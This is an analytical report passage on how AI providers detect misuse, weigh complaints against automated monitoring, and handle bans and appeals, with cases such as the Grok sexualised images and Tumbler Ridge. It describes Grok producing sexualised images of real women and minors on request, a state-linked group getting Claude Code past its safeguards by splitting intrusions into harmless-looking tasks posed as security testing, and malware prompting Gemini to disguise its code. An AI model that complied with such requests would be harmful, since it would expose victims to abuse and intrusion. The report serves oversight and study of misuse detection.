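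On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with duties that apply from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the search function now comes under rules on risk assessment, audits and access for researchers, while the status of ordinary chat remains open. The duty to answer notices under Article 16 comes from separate rules for hosts, so the designation doesn't settle how far that duty extends. OpenAI nevertheless provides a form for Article 16 notices.

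Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, explains that the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content cover a chatbot's output only if users share it with one another or come across it through search. The Act generally doesn't cover output in a one-to-one chat unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages.

Even the broadest reading of Article 16 would do little for the victim of the scam letter, who would have to give the location of the illegal item in the notice but has never seen the conversation. Someone whose altered picture is on a website can at least send a notice to the website, which is also a host. That may get the picture removed, but the account used to make it stays open.

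### Missing, late and false reports

Most victims never learn that an AI played a part, so they send no report. Those who do learn generally find out from the harm itself. A provider that closes a fraudster's account a week after a victim pays may protect the next target, but it can't return the money.

Some victims are also more likely to report than others. A well-known actress may have staff who search for fake pictures of her, while a schoolgirl may not know that hers exist. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them without their knowledge. Suppose half of the actresses in such pictures report them, but only one schoolgirl in twenty does. Ten reports from each group would then represent 20 actresses and 200 schoolgirls, but a provider that sets priorities by counting reports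 would treat the two problems as equal.

Some reports are false. Hosts have dealt with this longest in copyright, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets rights holders demand that they remove copied material. Automattic, the company behind the blog host WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that a single firm, Enforcity, sent it 838 unusable notices in the second half of 2025, or four or five a day. According to Automattic, the notices were AI-generated and concerned material it did not host, and Enforcity kept sending them after repeated explanations. Automattic suspects that such firms earn money for each notice, valid or not.

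These notices wasted staff time, but they were easy to reject because the material wasn't there. All 838 came from one sender, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all reports is false. Automattic also received complaints from lawyers and private individuals who cited the DSA and Europe's data protection law to demand the removal of allegedly defamatory posts. To assess these complaints, a reviewer has to separate fact from opinion in a dispute between strangers. The company says it routinely resists demands that threaten free expression, and tells users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it.

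An AI provider that has kept the conversation can check many accusations more easily than a blog host can. It loses that advantage if it automatically suspends accounts after a certain number of complaints, because a competitor or former partner can then get an account suspended by sending that many. The DSA requires online platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends plainly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

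### The Grok images

Outside complaints did force changes at xAI, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. xAI, an Elon Musk company that has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, owned the social platform X and had given Grok a public account there. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Anyone could see the request, who made it, the result and which model produced it, without having to trace anything.

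Cases had surfaced as early as May 2025, but the surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

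Users and the women in the pictures complained first. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January. The next day, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account saying that "lapses in safeguards" were being "urgently" fixed. X made its first official statement the same day, after nearly a week of protest. X threatened users with suspension and offered no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 5 January, Ofcom contacted X, and the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

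Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It found that 12,995 were sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million of some 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

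The estimates differ partly because the CCDH included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither team could establish who had consented, so neither figure is a count of victims.

The best-known estimate from the CCDH, a campaign group, is 23,000 sexualised images of children, extrapolated from 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This presents the central estimate as a minimum and treats the CCDH's category of sexualised images as if it were the legal category of child sexual abuse images.

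X and xAI restricted the feature in stages.

| Date (2026) | Days since 31 December | What changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January (9 January in some accounts) | 8 | Grok's X account made images only for paying users | Anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | 14 | X said the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, for payers either | The app and website still made sexual images in private |
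| 19 March | 78 | The app and website limited image-making to paying subscribers | Subscribers could still make images |

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction came three days after Ofcom's approach and significantly reduced the number of images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this restriction "simply made that generation profitable". The second restriction included blocks by country, according to the German broadcaster DW. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still produce swimwear pictures of real people the next morning. Grok's account later ignored most requests for bikinis but supplied leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

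Ordinary victims could hardly have brought this about alone. By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general had announced another. So many people were pressing the company at once that nobody can say which complaint made it act. The company put the strictest limits on the public account, where outsiders could count the pictures, and looser ones on the private app.

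X was also slow to take down what Grok had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

Outside researchers could do this work only because they could collect posts from X, which the company doesn't always welcome. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its data collection. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent.

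Regulators have moved more slowly than X did. The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February. Under the Act, Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images but not their creation in the separate Grok app. Vergnolle, writing in December 2026, while the Commission's case was still open, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would be a small team even if its only job were to read complaints.

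In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection laws. The company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). New Mexico then sued too, claiming that the companies ignored warnings from their own staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). If that is true, xAI had reports from people who could trace the images themselves.

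Ofcom's investigation reached its decision stage in October. By then X had met the targets it had agreed with the regulator for faster review of reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom is now concentrating on how X handles illegal content and complaints. The same article cites Reuters findings that Grok had kept making sexualised pictures of people even when users said the person had not consented.

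## False alarms and wrongful bans

In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 accounts were misusing the model. Serious misuse is probably much rarer at a large provider, so most flags can be wrong even if the monitor is good.

### Precision when misuse is rare

Call the number of accounts N, the base rate b, the detection rate r and the false-positive rate f. Then bN accounts are misusing the model, and the monitor flags brN of them. The other (1 − b)N accounts are innocent, and the monitor flags (1 − b)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

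precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which are misusing the model. Its monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 900 guilty accounts and 99,990 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the model, is about 0.9%.

Catching more of the misuse would barely improve the monitor's precision, which would still be only 1% if it caught all 1,000 guilty accounts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%. The base rate matters just as much. If one account in a hundred were misusing the model, almost half of the accounts the original monitor flagged would be guilty.

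A provider's base rate depends on what it counts as misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's securities filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This estimate covers violations of every kind and gives big spenders more weight than a count of accounts would. Still, ordinary rule-breaking seems common enough for a decent monitor to find it with tolerable precision, while people trying to build weapons are presumably much rarer.

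Providers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags something, but the software then misses more misuse. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared detectors on a test set of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts. Granite Guardian caught 95.2% of the attacks but also flagged 64.5% of the harmless prompts. Another detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, instead missed 39% of the attacks.

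### Adding a second check

Suppose the provider runs a second check on only the flagged accounts that keeps 95% of the guilty ones and 2% of the innocent ones. That leaves 855 guilty accounts and about 2,000 innocent ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 30%. The second check also makes human review practical. At ten minutes an account, one person would need about nine working years to read the original 100,890 flagged accounts, but about twelve weeks to read the remaining 2,855.

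The gain is easier to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that an account is misusing the model are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the first check multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 90, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, which is 47.5. After both flags, the odds are 4,275 to 9,999, a probability of about 30%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), derives the same rule. In its example, where one finding in twenty is real, a second check raises precision from 14% to 57%.

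A second check can't recover the 100 guilty accounts that the first one missed, and it misses 45 more, so the detection rate falls to 85.5%. Engineers therefore give the first check a low threshold for flagging. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold for their small first model that caught the vast majority of the attacks in their own test data. The extra false alarms were acceptable because a flag at that stage led to a closer look instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues could adjust the cost of their system by widening or narrowing the range of scores that triggered a review by the language model.

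This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. If a novelist's dialogue about poisoning looks like a real plot to the first model, it will probably look like one to the second. If such shared errors meant that the second check left 20% of the innocent accounts flagged instead of 2%, about 20,000 would remain flagged and precision would be only 4%. The paper recommends a second check that uses another company's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. For the novelist, checking the account's payments and history might be more useful than having another model read the dialogue.

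Outside reports can also be wrong. For illustration, if outsiders reported 200 of the 10 million accounts and were right about 50 of them, the other 150 reports would be mistaken or malicious.

| Method | Guilty accounts found | Innocent accounts suspected | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Both checks | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% | 85.5% |
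| Outside reports | 50 | 150 | 25% | 5% |

On these assumptions, reports are about as precise as the two checks together. They put far fewer innocent customers under suspicion, but they find only about a seventeenth as many guilty ones. With either method, most suspects are innocent, so a provider that banned all of them would mostly be banning the wrong people.

### When to act on a flag

Whether a 30% chance of misuse is enough depends on what the provider plans to do. Let p be the chance that the customer is misusing the model, H the harm that the action would avert if so, and C the cost of the action if the customer is innocent. Acting makes sense when

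p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (C + H). Banks weigh the same two costs when they decide whether to decline a card payment, as does Meta when it decides whether to remove a post.

The following figures are invented, for an account suspected of writing scam letters.

| Action | Cost if the customer is innocent | Harm averted if guilty | Act if the chance of misuse is above |
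|---|---|---|---|
| Block one reply | $1 | $50 | 2% |
| Warn the customer | $10 | $50 | 17% |
| Ban the account | $2,000 | $500 | 80% |

A flag from the first check, at 0.9%, wouldn't justify any of these actions. After the second check, at 30%, the provider should block the reply and warn the customer, but should not ban the account until a reviewer has found more evidence. Banning all 2,855 accounts would prevent about $430,000 of harm but cost innocent customers $4 million.

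The p in this rule is the probability that a conversation is harmful, which can be far lower than the classifier's score. Suppose engineers test a classifier on conversations of which half are harmful, and 95% of those scoring 0.95 are harmful. In live traffic, where one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, only about 0.2% of the conversations with that score would be harmful.

Some harms are so large that almost any suspicion justifies a block. If a reply could help someone make a nerve agent, refusing a hundred students to stop one poisoner is justified. But that doesn't by itself justify banning all hundred students, because once the provider has blocked the reply, a ban averts only the harm that the block wouldn't, such as a later attempt that gets through. The harm a ban averts, H, should therefore be measured against the next lightest action, not against doing nothing.

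If a provider wrongly bans someone with a $20 subscription, it loses $20 a month, while the customer may lose a week's work. A provider that considers only its own losses will ban small customers too readily. With big customers, it is tempted to be too lenient, and Anthropic has warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue.

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November allows the company to warn a user, or to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access, if it suspects a violation. The same condition applies to a warning and a ban, so customers can't tell from the policy how sure Anthropic has to be before it bans them. The policy covers blocking individual outputs separately.

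Anthropic explains on a help page that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. If such a threshold is a number of flags rather than a share of traffic, it would penalise companies for being large. For example, if the homework-help company's ten thousand pupils each send ten messages a day, and the software wrongly flags one message in a thousand, the company gets a hundred false flags a day.

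Customers may not notice mild measures. An innocent user who doesn't know that a request was downgraded can't complain, so the provider may never learn of its mistake. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturns (bans reversed after an appeal) on its website. The earliest of the four sets below covers the second half of 2024 and comes from Anthropic (2025). The last three columns are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

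| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

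The last row does not show that Anthropic gets more than one ban in ten wrong, as a critic might conclude, or that it gets fewer than four in a thousand wrong, as a defender might.

The owners of about 96 or 97 of every 100 accounts banned in that period did not appeal. Some were presumably spammers who opened new accounts instead. Others may have been innocent people who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble, or who switched to another company's chatbot. If all the unappealed bans were correct, there were about 42,000 wrongful bans in six months, or 230 a day. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

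Even the 42,000 is uncertain, because a reviewer may let a guilty customer back in as a second chance or reject an innocent customer's appeal. The Safeguards team decides appeals and also designs the detection systems, so a mistaken idea of what misuse looks like could affect both the ban and the appeal. According to the help page, replies are taking longer than usual. Appeals still pending on 30 June would count as appeals but not yet as overturns, which would make the success rate look lower than it is.

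The figures also mix different offences. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only Usage Policy violations in its count for early 2025. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The current rules bar people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, and companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Someone in Shanghai who used Claude only to ask for recipes would therefore be correctly banned under the rules, but would be a false positive in a search for misuse.

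Anthropic could measure the precision of its bans much better by having people outside the Safeguards team review a random sample, sorted by the rule involved. A sample of 1,000 would give the overall share of mistaken bans to within about three percentage points, not counting reviewers' errors.

### The jump in early 2026

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, when it banned 1.45 million. Appeals rose by about the same factor, but the number of overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic (2026) gives no reason for the jump in bans and doesn't break them down by rule. The broader list of offences can't explain the jump alone, because it already applied to late 2025.

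A crackdown on unsupported regions and resold accounts is a plausible cause. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic stepped up efforts to detect access from China. Anthropic looked at signals such as the time zone on a user's computer and targeted "transfer stations", which relay requests through overseas accounts. Okta, which sells login software, found resellers who pool accounts opened to collect free credits and sell access at a discount. Such accounts can be created in bulk. At one AI video service, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses.

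But appeals per ban hardly changed. If most of the extra ten million bans had hit bots, the rate should have dropped, because bots have little reason to appeal. Either many of the banned accounts were used by real people, perhaps including the resellers' customers, or the resellers appealed in bulk.

The campaigns Anthropic has publicly described are far too small to account for the rise. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and ThePrint reports that they came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at their peak. That is 0.03% of the half-year's bans. In another study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking over a whole year, though it included only cases with enough detail to analyse. The expansion of detection mentioned in the securities filing came in August and September, too late to have contributed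 to the rise.

The higher success rate of appeals would fit a regional crackdown. A time zone is weak evidence of where someone lives, and a traveller or an emigrant could clear up the mistake by showing where they live. It would also fit a more lenient review team, or one that worked through a backlog. (Okta reports that Anthropic planned to drop its time-zone check because it had developed other methods.)

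### What a ban costs the wrong person

On 17 April 2026, staff at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the only explanation was an email, probably automated, that mentioned a violation of the usage policy without naming the rule. Staff could appeal only through a Google Form. They also lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other tools, which they reportedly relied on every day. Patricio Molina, whom NDTV identifies as the firm's chief technology officer, complained on X, and the story spread. Access was restored after 15 hours, and the suspension was attributed to a false positive.

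Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the form or the publicity got the accounts back. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also calls the suspension a malfunction. That label is based on access having been restored, so the entry adds little to the news reports.

The case also shows how costs grow when a ban covers a whole firm. If each of 60 employees lost two hours of work worth $40 an hour, the mistake cost Belo $4,800. If a correct ban averts $500 of harm, as assumed earlier, a provider would have to be about 91% sure before banning the firm. It might be that sure about one employee and still have no evidence against the other 59. Anthropic's help page now explains how members of an organisation that is "on hold" can request a review, even if their own accounts are in good standing.

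An allegation on the forum Hacker News resembles the Belo case. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the user alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails. Each email was addressed to one person, so alpinisme first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. The company's administrators had received no warning either, and more than a day later nobody had answered the appeal. There is no independent confirmation of this account.

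On 5 June 2026, OpenAI also acknowledged on its status page, preserved in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It resolved the problem in 2 hours and 42 minutes and emailed the people affected, including about their subscriptions where relevant. The notice doesn't connect the issue to misuse detection, so it may have been an ordinary software fault. OpenAI found the mistake itself, so these users did not have to prove their innocence.

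Individuals have less leverage than a firm with a public following. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) collected complaints from paying users who said Anthropic had banned them immediately after an identity check. One said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and that Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. Anthropic did not comment, and these remain allegations. If they are accurate, the company may have treated citizenship as evidence of location, although its published rules at the time did not mention nationality.

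A user in Georgia published the letter he received about his ban. It said "Our automated systems detected a large number of signals" and that a team had reviewed them. The letter cited the usage policy but not the part he had supposedly violated. If he was actually banned because of his passport, he could have spent his appeal defending his conversations when he needed to prove where he lived.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their accounts or export their data. But depending on the violation, it may restrict what they can see and export, so someone wrongly accused of a serious offence could lose access to the conversations that would clear them.

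## What AI providers have caught, and how

Providers publish much more about the misuse they catch than about how they noticed it. Child safety is the exception, because Anthropic breaks down most of its reports by the method used to find the material.

### Child safety reports

In the United States, companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for images not yet on any hash list produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

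Automated scanning therefore produced at least 97% of the reports, even if all the others began with tips. That figure doesn't measure how much of the material scanning catches. Outsiders can't see uploads, so they rarely report what the software misses, and scanning would account for nearly all the reports even if it caught very little of the material.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months, more than eight times Anthropic's number. OpenAI has many more users, and neither company says how many files it scanned, so the difference doesn't mean that ChatGPT attracts eight times as many offenders. The number of reports can also exceed the number of people reported. OpenAI explained with its figures for early 2025 that it may send several reports about one user or one file, and that it sends further reports when it has more information about a serious case.

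More scanning produces more reports even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose customers upload a billion pictures a year, and one in a million is known abuse material. A provider that checks all the pictures will find about 1,000 of these, one that checks a tenth will find about 100, and one that checks none will find none.

Anthropic's figures rose steeply while its scanning expanded. In the first half of 2025, when Anthropic described using only hash matching, it reported 613 pieces of content. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 5,005 pieces for the second half, by which time the company was also using classifiers. But the classifiers can't explain most of the growth. In the first half of 2026, hash matching alone led to 12,614 reports, about twenty times the figure a year earlier (though one figure counts reports and the other counts files).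 Anthropic may have applied the matching to more products or obtained longer lists of known files. It may also have had more customers, or a few who uploaded large collections. Nobody can tell from the published totals whether these changes or a real increase in abuse caused the growth.

OpenAI's reports grew by 69% in a year, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Wider scanning is a less likely explanation here, because OpenAI was already scanning every picture and video uploaded to its consumer services in 2024. It used a hash database and classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. When a classifier flagged a file, OpenAI temporarily removed it, and a human moderator decided whether it was illegal before the company reported it. More users, new products, better tools or more abuse could each have raised the total. The number of matches per million files scanned would help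 distinguish between these causes, but neither company includes it in these figures.

### Notices and own-initiative action in Europe

The DSA requires hosts to publish how many notices they receive and how often they act on their own initiative. OpenAI has published these counts for 2025 and Anthropic for May to December 2025, both in spreadsheets that follow a common EU template. The totals for notices and own-initiative actions don't correspond to complaints and monitoring, so they don't give a direct comparison of the two methods.

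OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* counts an action as own-initiative if no official order or notice came before it, and says the figures cover "both proactive and reactive enforcement". Removing a chatbot after reading about it in a newspaper could presumably count as own-initiative.

The largest platforms use a similarly broad definition. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* compiles the reports of 30 large services for the second half of 2025, the first to follow the template in full. In a related analysis of 24 services, Maynard found that none had used the narrow definition. Wherever the data allowed a check, the own-initiative total covered everything the platform had started itself under its terms and conditions. Automated detection made up between 0% and about 99% of that total, so treating the whole total as the product of monitoring could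 be badly wrong.

The two totals also count different things: the notice total counts allegations, including unfounded ones, while the own-initiative total counts actions. If OpenAI removes a GPT and closes its creator's account, it counts two actions. It also records warnings under suspensions. If a company received 100 notices, 20 of them justified, and took 100 own-initiative actions against 50 items, the template would show 100 for each, even though the company found 20 violations through notices and 50 on its own.

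Both reports leave out a lot of traffic. OpenAI's report covers people in the EU who use ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum or the video generator Sora 1, but does not list the API. Anthropic's report covers only the features of its Claude.ai app that fall under the DSA, and includes web addresses that its search supplier blocks on Anthropic's instructions. So neither report shows how the company polices businesses that build products on its models.

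A count of notices also can't show whether the people who sent them got an answer. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin sent OpenAI twenty reports about harmful ChatGPT replies and received one response within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

Authorities contact OpenAI mostly through requests for user data. Governments made 794 of these requests in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests, while EU member states sent the company no DSA orders in 2025. Police who ask for someone's data often already suspect that person, so a request can alert the company to misuse. OpenAI doesn't say how often it closed an account as a result.

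### How individual cases came to light

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, which describe particular cases at length. The companies choose which cases to include, so readers can't use the reports to work out what share of misuse each method finds. The reports do give some idea of what a provider can see before anybody complains.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concerns networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company disrupted over three months. One of the Cambodian groups used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups where the scammers faked a discussion of investments among half a dozen members. They had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block.

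One of these texts reached an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI does not say whether the text led it to the accounts or it was already watching them. If the text did start the inquiry, it was an outside report sent by chance to someone who could have the logs searched. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also exchanged information that helped both investigate further, but OpenAI does not say which company noticed the scammers first.

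The Myanmar case shows what a provider can learn from a user's other activity. Staff at a scam centre used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. Some asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. These requests are much better evidence of fraud than a fluent sales message, and victims could not have reported them. The discovery may not have come from a classifier, since OpenAI also has investigators who look for scams, as it described in its EU report for 2024.

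The targets of a scam can also appear in the provider's logs. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and that it saw this happen with every operation in the report. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine gives the provider a copy, without knowing that the provider's model may have written it. OpenAI does not describe using such questions to find scammers. It could search for the web address or phone number in the message, but this would use the person's conversation for something they hadn't asked for.

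OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "Uyghur-related" people. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have reported a draft proposal. But because OpenAI found the requests so early, it couldn't confirm that anyone had built or used either tool.

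Anthropic itself also detected a more advanced operation, which it described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations. It had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was doing security tests. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. By then, the group had broken into a few of its targets.

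Google's clearest case began when its threat intelligence team identified a piece of experimental malware, PROMPTFLUX, in June. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, also from November 2025, describes how the program prompted Gemini for help disguising the program's own code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's computer, and disabled the resources connected with it.

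| Case | What led to its discovery | How long it had run | Known harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian text-message scam (ChatGPT) | Not stated; an investigator received one of the texts | Not stated | Texts sent in bulk; losses not stated |
| Myanmar scam centre (ChatGPT) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chinese surveillance proposals (ChatGPT) | Not stated | Not stated | None confirmed |
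| Espionage campaign (Claude) | Anthropic's own detection | Start not stated | A few of about thirty targets breached |
| PROMPTFLUX (Gemini) | The malware itself | Not stated | None known |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker (ChatGPT) | OpenAI's automated detection | Not stated | None at the time; eight people killed eight months later |

AI providers have a good reason to be vague about how they caught someone, because scammers adapt. OpenAI found some scammers telling ChatGPT to remove em dashes, apparently to hide their use of AI. A provider could still publish the dates when an account first broke the rules and when the company closed it, without revealing much about its methods.

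Threat reports also tend to make monitoring look better than it is, because the people who run the monitoring write them. When a provider misses something, the public is more likely to hear of it from a newspaper or a regulator, as happened with the Grok images. News coverage makes monitoring look worse than it is, because reporters rarely cover scams that a classifier stopped.

### Tumbler Ridge

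OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a member of staff before killing herself. About 25 other people were hurt.

OpenAI's ban on the suspect's account became public on 20 February, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems scanning for misuse had detected the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave more detail in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After software detected the account in June 2025, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did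 not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a referral to the police.

The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. What they recommended is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat and wanted to inform the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them.

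Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations had played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, he does not say whether any investigator recommended a referral. If one did, the monitoring and the first review both worked, and the failure was in the decision that followed.

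The wording of the threshold may have mattered as much as who applied it. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An attack eight months away is hardly imminent, so a rule like this tends to exclude people who begin planning early, even though early discovery gives the police the most time to act.

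After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it missed her for months. The company found the second account within about two weeks of her name becoming public and then gave it to the police. O'Leary does not say whether the second account ever set off the software that looks for violence. If it did not, the new conversations may have stayed below the threshold for a flag, or she may have learned to phrase her questions differently.

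O'Leary also writes in the letter that OpenAI had changed its referral rules "several months ago", with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that, under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. Reviewers still consider whether violence may be imminent, but they need less explicit evidence of it.

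The date of this change matters because, if it came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied the new rules to accounts it had already closed. OpenAI says this account would have qualified under those rules. The letter doesn't mention any review of closed accounts. Global News asked the company when the change took effect and got no answer.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised direct contacts with the country's police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses for violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

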